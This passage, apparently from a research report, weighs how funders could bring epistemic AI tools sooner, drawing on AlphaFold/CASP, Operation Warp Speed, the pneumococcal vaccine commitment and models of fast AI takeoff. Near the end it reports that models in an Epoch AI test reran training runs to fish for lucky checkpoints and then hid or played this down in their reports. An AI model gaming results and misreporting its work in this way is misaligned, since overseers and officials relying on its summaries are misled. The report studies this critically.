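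This suggests that a funder can bring a tool sooner by paying a team to combine ideas already circulating than by paying for another idea. It also means that the dates of individual ideas are a poor guide to when the finished tool would have arrived.

### Did the data and the test last longer?

The data and the test have outlasted several generations of methods, as Forethought's argument predicts. In 2008 CASP added a category for refinement, in which groups try to improve a rough prediction, because its organisers thought only physical simulation could achieve atomic accuracy. In 2020 no refined model came near AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reported in August 2026 that DeepMind had since dissolved the AlphaFold team, some of whose members had left more than a year before.

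CASP held its 17th round in 2026. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a Tianjin team won several categories with a system that runs several prediction programs in parallel and picks the best result. The archive is also still essential. Zheng (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, found that general coding agents predict structures reasonably well when they can search the sequence and structure databases, but much worse when they can't.

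Still, the test lasted only because its organisers kept changing it. AlphaFold 2 made CASP's old difficulty classes nearly irrelevant, and CASP now also covers RNA and how proteins bind to small molecules. AlphaFold 2 has stayed useful for longer than most bot scaffolding, since other researchers were still building on it years later.

CASP's largest contribution may have been attracting DeepMind. Moult says the company chose the problem because it could tell clearly whether it had succeeded. A good test can therefore bring in a much larger investor, which is the indirect route Finnveden described. But CASP had been running for over 20 years before DeepMind entered, so a funder who starts a test may wait a long time for such an investor.

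### What forecasting and reasoning tools lack

ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments already give forecasting blind tests like CASP, but a forecasting team, unlike AlphaFold's, has to compete with every new general model. In 2020 no general AI model was about to predict protein structures as a side effect of getting better at other things, and AlQuraishi had criticised drug companies for not investing in the problem, so a specialised team could get years ahead.

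Forecasting data are also much poorer. One solved structure gives the positions of thousands of atoms, and it remains as useful 30 years later. A resolved question about an election gives only a yes or no, which doesn't show whether 70% was the right probability, and patterns from the elections of the 1990s may no longer hold. A model would probably learn much less from even 170,000 resolved questions than from the Protein Data Bank.

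Many of the most important questions, such as what a rejected policy would have done or whether a philosophical argument is sound, have no ground truth to collect. Biology has a milder version of this problem. Bigler-Coyne describes a similar test, inspired by CASP, for predicting what proteins do, but AlQuraishi doubted that this problem would attract DeepMind as strongly as structure prediction had, partly because "function" is hard to define. Anyone building a CASP for policy advice would face the same difficulty, because the assessors would need to agree on what counts as a right answer before the first round.

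## Vaccines: two programmes whose time gained has been estimated

A trial shows whether vaccinated people fall ill less often than others, so vaccine developers rarely have to argue about what counts as a right answer. That makes it easier to pay for speed, and two large programmes have done so. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines, probably brought large-scale vaccination forward by about six months, at a cost of around $3 billion for each month gained. Donors who promised to top up the price of a pneumonia vaccine for poor countries may have gained one to five years, at $25–125 million for each month gained. Both programmes gained time mostly in making and delivering vaccines, because the successful vaccines were already in human trials when the money arrived.

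### Steps that Warp Speed ran in parallel

A company normally tests a vaccine on animals, then on fewer than 100 people to check that it is safe, then on up to a few hundred, and finally on thousands. It usually waits for the last trial to succeed before building factories for mass production. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, explains that companies go step by step partly to limit their losses. Earlier trials show whether the later, more expensive ones are worth running.

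The losses could otherwise be large. According to *Development of vaccines for SARS-CoV-2*, 30% of drugs and vaccines fail in the first phase of human trials, 69% of the rest fail in the second, and 42% of the remainder fail in the third. Regulators then reject 15% of those left. The chance of passing all four stages is 0.70 × 0.31 × 0.58 × 0.85, or about 11%.

The US government announced Warp Speed on 15 May 2020 and gave contracts to six vaccine makers. GAO reports that the companies overlapped the usual steps. At least half began human trials before finishing certain animal studies, relying where possible on data from earlier vaccines built with the same technology. By January 2021, five companies had started their largest trials, all before completing their smallest ones. One company said it reviewed its second-phase results in three weeks instead of the usual six months.

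Much of this overlap needed urgency and cooperative regulators more than money, but money mattered more for factories. Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, point out that firms typically wait for proof that a vaccine works before they build at commercial scale, which delays mass vaccination by at least six months after approval. A government that signs a contract before approval takes on some of the risk, so the firm can build during the trials.

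Suppose a factory costs $500 million. Given the failure rates above, a vaccine entering its last trial has a 49% chance of reaching the market, so about half of the factories built at that stage will be useless. Each useful factory therefore costs about $1 billion, but it is ready at least six months sooner. A government facing a pandemic has a very good reason to pay the extra $500 million, but a company that is paid the same price whenever it delivers has little reason to.

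To reduce the risk of failure, Warp Speed also backed six vaccine candidates based on three technologies. If each had an independent 49% chance of succeeding in its last trial, there was a 98% chance that at least one would succeed. The real odds were probably lower, because all six trained the immune system to attack the same protein on the virus's surface, and a problem with that target could have made them all fail.

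Regulators still wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose, and one factory had to wait 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to ship within a week. The programme's goal was 300 million doses, with the first due by January 2021. The first doses came on time, but companies had released only 63.7 million by the end of January.

### How much of the speed was the programme's own

A new vaccine usually takes ten years to develop, according to *Expert Opinions on the Most Promising Treatments and Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19*, a survey of more than 1,000 virus specialists in May 2020. *Pandemic preparedness and response* reports that the first Covid vaccines were approved 326 days after the virus's genome was sequenced. The difference of more than nine years is not a measure of the time Warp Speed saved.

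Ten years is a rough figure. The survey gives 5 years for the first Ebola vaccine, while *An Overview of Vaccines against SARS-CoV-2 in the COVID-19 Pandemic Era* gives about 27, presumably because they count from different starting points. More importantly, much of the slow work on Covid vaccines was done before the pandemic. Researchers had spent years on mRNA vaccines, which give the body's cells the genetic code for a viral protein. Their makers could start from the published genome without growing the virus.

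Researchers had also learned a lot from earlier coronavirus outbreaks. *A Snapshot of the Global Race for Vaccines Targeting SARS-CoV-2* describes how they began developing vaccines against SARS and MERS, two related diseases, but the work dwindled when the outbreaks subsided. Neither disease had an approved vaccine by 2020. The abandoned projects still saved time on Covid vaccines, which their funders could hardly have predicted.

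The first Covid vaccines were in human trials by the end of March 2020, about seven weeks before Warp Speed began. The programme therefore accounts for none of the time that companies saved in designing those vaccines, and only part of the time they saved afterwards.

Forecasts made at the time are one way to estimate that part. *A review of COVID-19 vaccines in development* (Sanicas, Sanicas and colleagues, 2020) reports that experts expected a fast-tracked vaccine in about 12 to 18 months. Counting from January 2020, the vaccines arrived one to seven months earlier than that. But the experts were assuming a fast track, so their forecast doesn't show when vaccines would have arrived without public money.

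Pfizer's vaccine is a better comparison. Pfizer turned down US government money for development and accepted only an advance order, worth $1.95 billion, for doses it would deliver after authorisation. American regulators authorised its vaccine in December 2020, a week before Moderna's, which had Warp Speed's full support. Warp Speed may therefore have done little to bring forward the first authorisation. However, Pfizer is an imperfect control, because the order reduced its risk and its partner BioNTech had support from the German government. Moderna was also much smaller and could hardly have paid for trials and factories on that scale itself.

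Warp Speed probably mattered more for the number of doses available soon after approval. If companies would otherwise have waited to build, the programme gained about six months. If most would have built at their own risk, it might have gained only two. If it was also responsible for the five months one company saved between trials, the six-month gain rises to 11.

GAO counts about $13 billion committed by the end of 2020, and Conversable Economist (2021) puts the total cost at $18 billion. Dividing $18 billion by six months gives $3 billion per month gained, with a range from $1.2 billion ($13 billion over 11 months) to $9 billion ($18 billion over two). These figures overstate the cost of each month gained, because much of the money bought doses that the government would have had to buy anyway. If half the money went to those doses, the central estimate falls to $1.5 billion per month.

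### What earlier supply was worth

Castillo and colleagues estimate that the pandemic was doing $1 trillion of harm a month worldwide, twice the monthly loss in economic output alone. Warp Speed mainly served Americans, so only part of that figure can be counted towards its benefits. But even a tenth, $100 billion, is more than 30 times the central estimate of the cost of gaining a month. According to Conversable Economist, the programme may have had the best ratio of benefits to costs of any government programme in history. Later simulations found that vaccines available 30 to 90 days earlier might have prevented 53,000 to 130,000 more deaths in the United States by July 2021.

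The value of an extra factory depends on how many already exist. Castillo and colleagues modelled the benefit of being able to produce a given number of vaccine courses a year. A course is all the doses one person needs.

| Courses a year | Benefit over two years | Months until 70% of the world is vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $10.5 trillion | 66 |
| 2 billion | $15.0 trillion | 34 |
| 3 billion | $17.4 trillion | 23 |
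| 4 billion | $18.8 trillion | 18 |

They took 3 billion as the likely capacity for 2021. Alex Tabarrok, one of the co-authors, adds in *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (Marginal Revolution, 2021) that advance contracts were worth $2.4 trillion if they raised capacity from 2 billion to 3 billion. But nobody knows how much capacity the companies would have built without the contracts.

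Castillo and colleagues also asked whether it was still worth adding capacity a year into the pandemic. Capacity for another billion courses a year would have brought forward vaccination of 70% of the world by 5 months if the factories opened in April 2021, a benefit of $989 billion, and by 4.3 months if they opened in July, a benefit of $576 billion. Each month's delay would therefore have reduced the benefit by about $138 billion.

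Governments were paying $6 to $40 per course at the time. At those prices, a billion courses would have cost $6–40 billion, or roughly $1–9 billion per month gained, close to the range for Warp Speed. Courses from new capacity might have cost more than those under existing deals, but the benefit was at least $576 per course, so governments could have paid many times these prices and still gained more than they spent.

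In the April case, each month gained is worth about $200 billion, only a fifth of the pandemic's monthly harm. This is partly because countries vaccinate the elderly and health workers first, which prevents a large share of the deaths. Reaching the 70% mark a month sooner is therefore worth much less than starting a month sooner.

The contracts could also have rewarded speed better. Castillo and colleagues recommend paying for production capacity, because a firm paid for a fixed number of doses earns the same whether it delivers them slowly from a small factory or quickly from a large one.

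### A promise to buy pneumococcal vaccine

Donors had already tried a version of this idea against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis and was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion towards an advance market commitment, a promise made before a product is on sale to pay extra for it once it exists. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who helped design the rules, describe them in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020).

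Companies competed for ten-year contracts to supply 73 poor countries through Gavi, an international alliance that buys vaccines. They could charge at most $3.50 a dose. Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised X million a year could claim X/200 of the fund. GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million in 2010, which entitled them to

30 ÷ 200 × $1.5 billion = $225 million each.

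Gavi paid this as an extra $3.50 a dose until the money ran out. Each company received $7 a dose for its first 64 million or so doses, about a fifth of what it would deliver over ten years, and $3.50 a dose for the rest. The link to annual capacity was meant to prevent the slow delivery that Castillo and colleagues later warned about. If the fund had paid a bonus on every dose regardless of capacity, a single supplier with a small factory could have collected the whole fund.

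By 2016, 60 of the 73 countries were using the vaccine. Kremer and colleagues estimate that it had saved 700,000 lives by 2020. That estimate counts all the lives the vaccine saved, but the promise deserves credit only for those saved because it got the vaccine to children sooner.

### The comparison with rotavirus vaccine

To estimate that, Kremer and colleagues compared pneumococcal vaccine with the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. Gavi bought rotavirus vaccine over a similar period without an advance commitment. For each vaccine, they divided the share of children covered in Gavi countries by the share covered worldwide, and tracked this ratio from the year the vaccine was first introduced anywhere. Gavi countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for pneumococcal vaccine than for rotavirus vaccine.

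They then calculated how many children would have gone without the pneumococcal vaccine if it had spread as slowly as the other vaccine. For each year, they multiplied the gap between the two ratios by worldwide pneumococcal coverage and by the number of infants in Gavi countries. The total was 67 million children, who together would have lost over 12 million years of healthy life.

If the promise caused the whole difference, $1.5 billion gained nearly 60 months, at about $25 million a month. The faster rollout also meant buying roughly 200 million more doses at the ordinary price of $3.50, which raises the cost to $37 million a month.

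Pneumococcal vaccine spread faster than rotavirus vaccine, but the comparison doesn't establish that the promise was the cause. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no valid counterfactual. Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), an evaluation for Gavi, lists several other differences. An earlier rotavirus vaccine had caused a rare but serious bowel problem, so until 2009 the World Health Organization restricted the ages at which children could get its successors. Rotavirus vaccine also had worse shortages, and Gavi had learned from introducing it by the time pneumococcal vaccine arrived.

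Other differences favored rotavirus vaccine, which is easier to make and usually takes two doses instead of three. The ratio can also mislead, because it rises if richer countries adopt a vaccine slowly, even when poor ones adopt it no faster than usual.

Boston Consulting Group also compared Gavi countries with the 50 countries just too rich for Gavi's help. Coverage with pneumococcal vaccine was 1.7 times as high in Gavi countries as in those 50, while rotavirus vaccine had spread less in Gavi countries. Gavi's general support covered both vaccines, so something specific to pneumococcal vaccine, possibly the promise, seems to have helped. But middle-income countries were paying at least $15 a dose for pneumococcal vaccine, and that price alone could explain why they fell behind.

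### The case that the firms were nearly there

Critics say the donors chose the wrong vaccine. *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000. Poor countries lacked it because of its price, not because the research hadn't been done. Pfizer and GSK received 82% of the fund. *Saving the pneumococcal AMC and GAVI* (Light, 2011) calls the arrangement a costly "surplus contract", and Healthy Skepticism says the fund bought extra doses of vaccines that companies had already developed for rich markets.

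The critics are right about the research. Both companies had suitable vaccines in late-stage development when the donors made their choice in 2006, and Boston Consulting Group concludes that both would have reached the market anyway. GSK had decided in 2004 to build a $510 million factory for the vaccine in Singapore. Some forecasters expected a third maker by 2015 or 2016, but the Serum Institute of India qualified only in 2019, even with direct grants. The vaccine is very hard to make, and a promise of future sales couldn't make it easier.

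Their case is weaker if they mean that the promise gained no time at all. Pfizer says the expected orders led it to invest $200 million in its Irish factory in 2011. The new vaccines reached poor countries one year after rich ones, compared with nine years for the earlier pneumococcal vaccine and eight for the vaccine against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer. But the companies had designed the new versions partly for poorer markets, so they probably planned a short delay from the start. Gavi's summary of the final evaluation reports no evidence of faster research. It credits the scheme with speeding up supply and uptake, but says demand might have been high without it.

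If the promise accounts for only one of the five years, it cost $125 million per month gained rather than $25 million. That range seems reasonable, though the promise could have gained less than a year.

The scheme's own design also caused some delay. Gavi and its purchasing partner UNICEF held back part of the orders, hoping to attract a third manufacturer, so GSK and Pfizer expanded less than they might have. Technical problems made the shortages worse. Countries that had planned to introduce the vaccine in 2012 or 2013 did so about 14 months late on average, mainly because vaccine was in short supply.

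MSF also thinks that Gavi paid too much per dose. Kremer and colleagues reply that offering too little would have been a worse mistake, because the companies might have refused. Offering $2 a dose instead of $3.50 would have been worthwhile only if the risk of refusal was below 1.5%, assuming Gavi could have spent any savings on other programmes that produce a year of healthy life for $1,638, the average income in its countries. If other programmes could produce a year of healthy life for $150, a risk of up to 25% would have been acceptable. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one of the companies would probably have taken less.

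### Which of these conditions hold for AI tools

Warp Speed and the pneumococcal promise had three advantages: a known target, a long delay by default, and waiting that money could remove.

Some epistemic tools have a known target that a funder can check, such as whether a research assistant finds the right papers or whether a forecaster beats the market over three months. But a promise to pay for a tool that advises on strategy or philosophy might attract a product that meets the written requirements and helps nobody. Kremer and colleagues discuss this risk for vaccines that are still far from being developed, and suggest that buyers pay a small share themselves so that no money goes to a product nobody wants. A funder could likewise top up what ministries pay for a forecasting tool, instead of rewarding developers for passing a test.

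Without a targeted programme, the delay is often short. General models are only about six months behind specialised forecasters, so even a perfectly designed programme can't gain years. Users who can't pay or who adopt slowly may wait much longer, like the countries that waited nine years for a vaccine already on sale elsewhere. But a tool's lead ends once a general model matches it, whereas a vaccinated child stays protected after a cheaper vaccine comes out.

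It is also less clear which delays money could remove for AI tools. Software needs no factory, and one good AI forecaster can serve a thousand ministries with enough computing power, so the largest time saving from the vaccine programmes has no close equivalent.

The closest equivalent for AI tools is probably the security reviews, purchasing rules and staff training that a ministry goes through after a tool is finished. A funder could pay to start these on an early version. If a review costs $200,000 and half of the tools turn out to be useless, each useful early review costs $400,000, which is cheap if it saves six months. Money can't shorten other waits. Vaccine trials needed two months of follow-up, and similarly a forecast about 2030 can't be scored before 2030.

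## What a month gained is worth when AI progress is very fast

Every estimate so far assumes that AI keeps improving at roughly its recent pace. In a fast takeoff, AI would speed up AI research so much that years of progress fit into months. Each month gained would then matter more because more would happen in it, but most ways of getting the tools sooner would save less time.

### How years of progress could fit into months

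AI improves because developers use more computing power and because researchers write better software. Eth and Davidson count training methods, data and scaffolding as software. At present people direct most of this research, and a company can hire only so many good researchers. Once an AI system can do all of the research, the company can run a huge number of copies of it. The copies find better software, which makes them more capable or cheaper to run, so they find the next improvement sooner. This loop can run on the chips a company already has, so it doesn't have to wait for new ones, which take a long time to design and manufacture.

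However, researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further one takes more work. Experiments also need chips, and training a new model can take months. Eth and Davidson expect these obstacles to slow the loop but perhaps not stop it, because better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs cheaper.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) quantify the loop. Their model starts when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This multiplies research labour by 900 but speeds up progress by much less than that, because the copies share the same chips and repeat one another's work. In a simple version of the model, the 30-fold increase in researchers speeds up software progress 2.8-fold, and the faster thinking speeds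 it up another 5.5-fold, for a total of 15-fold. Five AI researchers gave lower guesses, equivalent to about 10-fold on average. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 2-fold to 32-fold, with a median of 8-fold.

They assume that software accounts for half of recent AI progress and hold computing power constant. Making software progress eight times as fast therefore makes overall AI progress four times as fast, so three years of progress would take nine months.

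Whether the pace then rises or falls depends on r, the returns to research discussed earlier. The model gives

time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(p × (1/r − 1)),

where p is about 0.3 and allows for duplicated work and scarce chips. Software has recently doubled about every three months, so at eight times the speed the first doubling takes 11 days. Three years of overall progress needs 24 doublings. If r stayed constant, they would take:

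| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for three years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 6 months |
| 1.0 | the same | 9 months |
| 0.8 | 5% longer | 17 months |

Davidson and Houlden's median for r is 1.2, just above 1, the point where progress speeds up. They began with the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, nearly tripled it to allow for gains in capability and improvements after training, and then cut it because the company's hardware would no longer be growing and the easy improvements would be running out. Each adjustment is a judgment, and slightly different ones would put r below 1. Their range of 0.4 to 3.6 seems about as wide as it should be.

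Software progress also has a limit. They guess that software could become between a million and 10^16 times more efficient before reaching it, which would take 6 to 16 years at the recent rate of progress. In the model, r falls as software approaches the limit.

Running the model many times with different values gives a chance of about 60% that at least three years of progress fit into one year, about 40% that they fit into four months, and about 20% that ten years fit into one year. Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in the exact figures. Holding computing power constant probably lowers them, while leaving out pauses for safety testing and legal advice raises them.

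### How far AI can do the research now

AI is already speeding up research at the companies that build it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined the size of this effect at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.) Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

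AI progress could double in speed without becoming self-sustaining. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine when progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, and calculate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents launched, and they think this figure has been rising.

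That estimate leaves out research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this on eight new AI research tasks. A model proposed experiments, a second AI system wrote and ran the code, and each attempt had 40 hours on a single chip. The 24 human experts worked under the same limits. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's result with less than half the computing time, a 2.3-fold advantage (interval 1.15 to 4.37). This kind of efficiency had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The model cost about $280 per attempt, compared with about $9,100 for the experts.

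Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, which moves the model's median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the loop becomes self-sustaining under most plausible assumptions if AI directs every experiment, but only under favorable assumptions if a third of research spending still goes to people.

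The models were mostly getting faster at reaching good results, though. The quality of their final results had doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component. The human experts didn't invent anything in their 40 hours either, so the lack of invention may be due more to the tasks than to the models. The tasks were also easy to score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of them, the models' efficiency fell by roughly half, although that could be chance with so few tasks.

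*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a new training method. Epoch compared their results with a recent human invention that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Newer models that already knew the human method still didn't fully match it. The test covered only one invention, and a method good enough to publish is a high bar, but inventing a method is closer to what a self-sustaining loop would require than tuning a known recipe is.

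The 2026 results make a substantial speed-up likely and don't rule out more extreme versions, but they also suggest that a takeoff might not improve every kind of AI equally. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's latest tests of the skills used in AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a takeoff in "narrow" capabilities, such as finding more efficient algorithms, that leaves broader ones behind. In that case, models could become very good at AI research while tools for philosophy or strategy kept improving at about their old pace.

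In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say that even broad progress in AI would change society only as fast as people and organisations can change. They give the example of medicine, where AI may find drugs much faster but clinical trials still take years. They don't treat such delays as fixed, and ask whether drug testing could go faster too. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds that AI progress itself may have to wait for data from real-world experiments.

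This view is compatible with Davidson and Houlden's model, which covers what happens inside one AI company. Capabilities could advance greatly in the six months a ministry takes to approve last year's software. The company and a few senior officials would then have to make important decisions very quickly, using whatever tools they already trusted.

### What share of decisions a lead covers

A simple model shows what an earlier tool is worth for such decisions. Suppose a government will have to decide whether to halt a dangerous training run, and the decision is equally likely to come at any point in a window of W months. If effort makes a tool available T months sooner, and both arrival dates fall within the window, the tool is ready in an extra

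T ÷ W

of cases. A gain of 3 months in a window of 36 adds 3 ÷ 36, or about 8%.

If everything runs six times faster, the window shrinks to 6 months and the gain to half a month, but the gain is still about 8% of the window (0.5 ÷ 6). That pace is between the threefold that Davidson and Houlden consider likely and the tenfold they consider unlikely. A fast takeoff doesn't change the value of a given effort if tools, rivals and decisions all speed up equally.

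Very fast AI progress changes the value of a calendar month. One month covers 2.8% of a 36-month window and 17% of a 6-month window. But the same software lead lasts only a sixth as long, so the nine months that Metaculus attributed to good scaffolding would become six weeks. The formula for adding researchers also gives a sixth of the old gain, because there is only a sixth as much time left to save. Each month gained might cost a funder no more than before, since the project also ends sooner, but recruiting a team can easily take longer than the half month it would gain.

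The 8% is the share of decisions for which the tool is newly available, which is much larger than the share it improves. If half of the decision-makers use it, and it raises their chance of deciding well by 10 percentage points, the improvement is

8.3% × 0.5 × 10% = 0.4%,

or four better decisions in every thousand. That is a good return if one of them might prevent a catastrophe, and a poor one if they are about office supplies.

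The rule also depends on where the window falls. If the tool would have arrived before the window opened, bringing it forward adds nothing for these decisions. If it would have arrived two months after the window closed, a three-month gain covers only the last month. Decisions may also be spread unevenly. A company might face the biggest ones early, such as whether to let AI systems run its research with little supervision. If a third of the decisions come in the first month of a six-month takeoff, having the tool from the first day instead of the middle of that month covers another 17% of all the decisions, twice as many as if they were spread evenly.

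### Leads that don't shrink

Some work can't be done six times faster. Recording how people make decisions over a year takes a year, and so does building a one-year track record of scored forecasts. If a rival would have to wait just as long, a three-month head start remains three months however fast the models improve. That head start covers half of the decisions in a six-month window, compared with 8% in a three-year window.

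The order in which people do things then matters a great deal. Suppose a ministry won't rely on a forecaster until it has seen a year of its results, and a six-month takeoff begins nine months from now. A team that starts today has its record in month 12 and can help with decisions in the second half of the takeoff. A team that starts three months later has its record in month 15, just as the takeoff ends, so it misses that half of the decisions too. Another three months of delay would make no difference, because the team would already be too late to help with any of them.

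Institutional work has the same property, since committees don't meet more often when models improve. A funder who expects a takeoff therefore has a reason to start with security reviews and staff training and leave the software until later. The reviews should cover the whole category of tool, or at least allow its model to be replaced with a newer one, since approval for only one model would be of little use if that model were outdated by the time the approval came.

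A lead gained on a step that runs at human speed can still disappear if AI makes the wait unnecessary. A model with a strict training cut-off date, of the kind Finnveden recommended, could make a year's worth of forecasts about past events in an afternoon, and a ministry might accept those as a track record if it trusted the cut-off. AI could also shorten the wait somewhat by drafting the ministry's review documents, though the meetings would still have to take place.

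### Which capability comes first

A small gain can put a protective capability ahead of a dangerous one only if the two would otherwise arrive close together. Suppose a planner thinks a protective tool is equally likely to arrive at any time from a year before the dangerous capability to a year after it. Bringing the tool forward by three months changes the order only if it would otherwise have arrived up to three months after the dangerous capability. That covers 3 of the 24 months, or 12.5% of cases. Here too, the share stays the same if everything speeds up equally, because the 3 months and the 24 months shrink by the same factor.

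Some things may speed up more than others. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) mentions the danger of AI that can tailor persuasion to each person with superhuman skill. Suppose that, at today's pace, such AI is 12 months of model progress away and a fact-checker good enough to counter it is 7 months away. Websites would then need 4 months to test the fact-checker and build it in.

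| | Persuasion | Fact-checker in use | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | month 12 | month 7 + 4 = 11 | the fact-checker, by 1 month |
| Models improve six times faster | month 2 | month 1.2 + 4 = 5.2 | the persuasion, by 3.2 months |

The takeoff reverses the order in which the two capabilities arrive, because the dangerous one depends only on models, while the protective one also has to wait for people. Better software can't restore the original order, because even if a team had the finished fact-checker today, websites would need until month 4 to build it in, which is two months too late. The only remedy is for websites to start their part of the work earlier, perhaps by testing a weaker version.

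A gain that doesn't reverse the order may still be useful. If the fact-checker comes into use one month earlier in the fast case, people face the persuasion unprotected for 2.2 months instead of 3.2. That helps if the harm builds up gradually, as it would with a flood of false stories, but not if the main damage comes from a single event, such as an election in month 2.

Building a tool sooner makes no difference if people start using it on the same date. If websites review new software only once a year, in month 9, it doesn't matter whether the fact-checker is ready in month 5 or month 8. This could happen in an early takeoff. Forethought expects that if AI could do all AI research by the end of 2027, governments and most industries outside software would have adopted fairly little AI by then. Leaders who had never used a forecasting tool would first encounter one during an emergency, when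 they are probably least inclined to experiment.

### Whether effort counts for more if takeoff comes soon

People who expect AI to take over AI research within a year or two often argue that work aimed at that scenario matters most, because they consider it the most dangerous case and few others have prepared for it. A note that Forethought describes as rough compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, and reaches a more mixed conclusion.

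A later date gives people time to gather money, train researchers and work out what to do. The effective altruism movement has grown by 10 to 25% a year, and at that rate it would be two to seven times as large by the end of 2035. Forethought also expects later takeoffs to be slower, which gives institutions more warning. But governments and other donors would also have more time to notice the problem, so each extra person or dollar would probably make less difference.

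Forethought therefore favors different timelines for two aims. It thinks effort to prevent AI systems from seizing control has the most leverage if full automation is 2 to 10 years away. People who already know the field can do most at the short end of that range, because there is no time to train others. Funders can do more at the long end, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a hurry. For making the future better if humans keep control, which includes improving how society reasons, Forethought favors cases where full automation is more than ten years away. Humanity is then more likely to avoid a takeover, and the work is only useful if it does.

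Taken at face value, this counts against hurrying epistemic tools for a takeoff in 2027. But a forecaster that helps a government recognise a dangerous model would also help to prevent a takeover, so such tools don't serve only the second aim. Washout also matters, because a three-month lead that halves every six months would still be worth about three weeks at the end of 2027, but less than a minute at the end of 2035. Work on the software itself is therefore useful mainly if takeoff comes early. Better institutions, and people who know how to use forecasts, could still be useful in 2035, and they may take that long to develop.

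A funder also has to multiply leverage by the chance of each scenario, as Forethought acknowledges. A project that would do twice as much good in an early takeoff as in a late one should still aim at the late one if that is more than twice as likely. The faster progress of 2026 makes an early takeoff more likely than it seemed when Forethought published its note in January, which strengthens the case for work that can be finished within a year. It still wouldn't be sensible to abandon slow work, some of which has to begin now to be ready even by 2035.

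### The costs of arriving earlier

A tool that improves reasoning might also improve AI research, and so speed up AI in general. This risk is fairly direct for forecasting, because a company that can predict how an experiment will turn out doesn't need to use chips to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 AI experiments. By their measure, models had already closed half the gap between a naive guess and the best accuracy that random variation allows.

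Forethought's reply that tools far from core AI research would have very little effect seems reasonable for a program trained to forecast elections, but less convincing for a research assistant that reads machine-learning papers. An outside group would probably add little by building forecasters for AI experiments, however, because AI companies have strong reasons to build their own. A tool that sped up all of AI by 1% for three years would bring takeoff forward by 11 days. That is much less than a three-month gain, but everyone would lose those 11 days of preparation, while only the tool's users would benefit from the three months. A funder can reduce the risk by choosing tools for policy questions and leaving the forecasting of AI experiments to the companies.

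**Earlier tools could leave less time for research that must happen in sequence.** In such research, each step depends on the result of the one before. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that more time gives a researcher more rounds of learning, whereas more chips only allow more experiments per round. If earlier tools bring takeoff forward, safety researchers lose calendar time they need, and hiring more researchers later can't fully replace it. The tool project may also take people away from safety research today.

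The usual answer is that AIs doing research will get through the steps faster. An AI that thinks 30 times as fast as a person could do two and a half years of thinking in a month. That would help greatly with a mathematical proof but much less with a study that has to wait for a long training run or follow how people's beliefs change over a year, and somebody would still have to check that the AI's work was honest. So the objection is strongest against projects that hire the few people already doing slow experiments of that kind.

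**People could trust poor tools too early.** In Epoch AI's test, both models reran nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Claude Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned the reruns only in passing in its report. GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its report entirely. Epoch AI's researchers found out because they checked everything, but a minister with ten minutes to read a summary would have believed the reports.

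The damage could also outlast the tool's head start. Suppose a three-month lead lets a tool improve 8% of decisions by 6 points each. If officials then keep using it after a better one appears, and half of all decisions are one point worse as a result, the loss cancels the whole gain.

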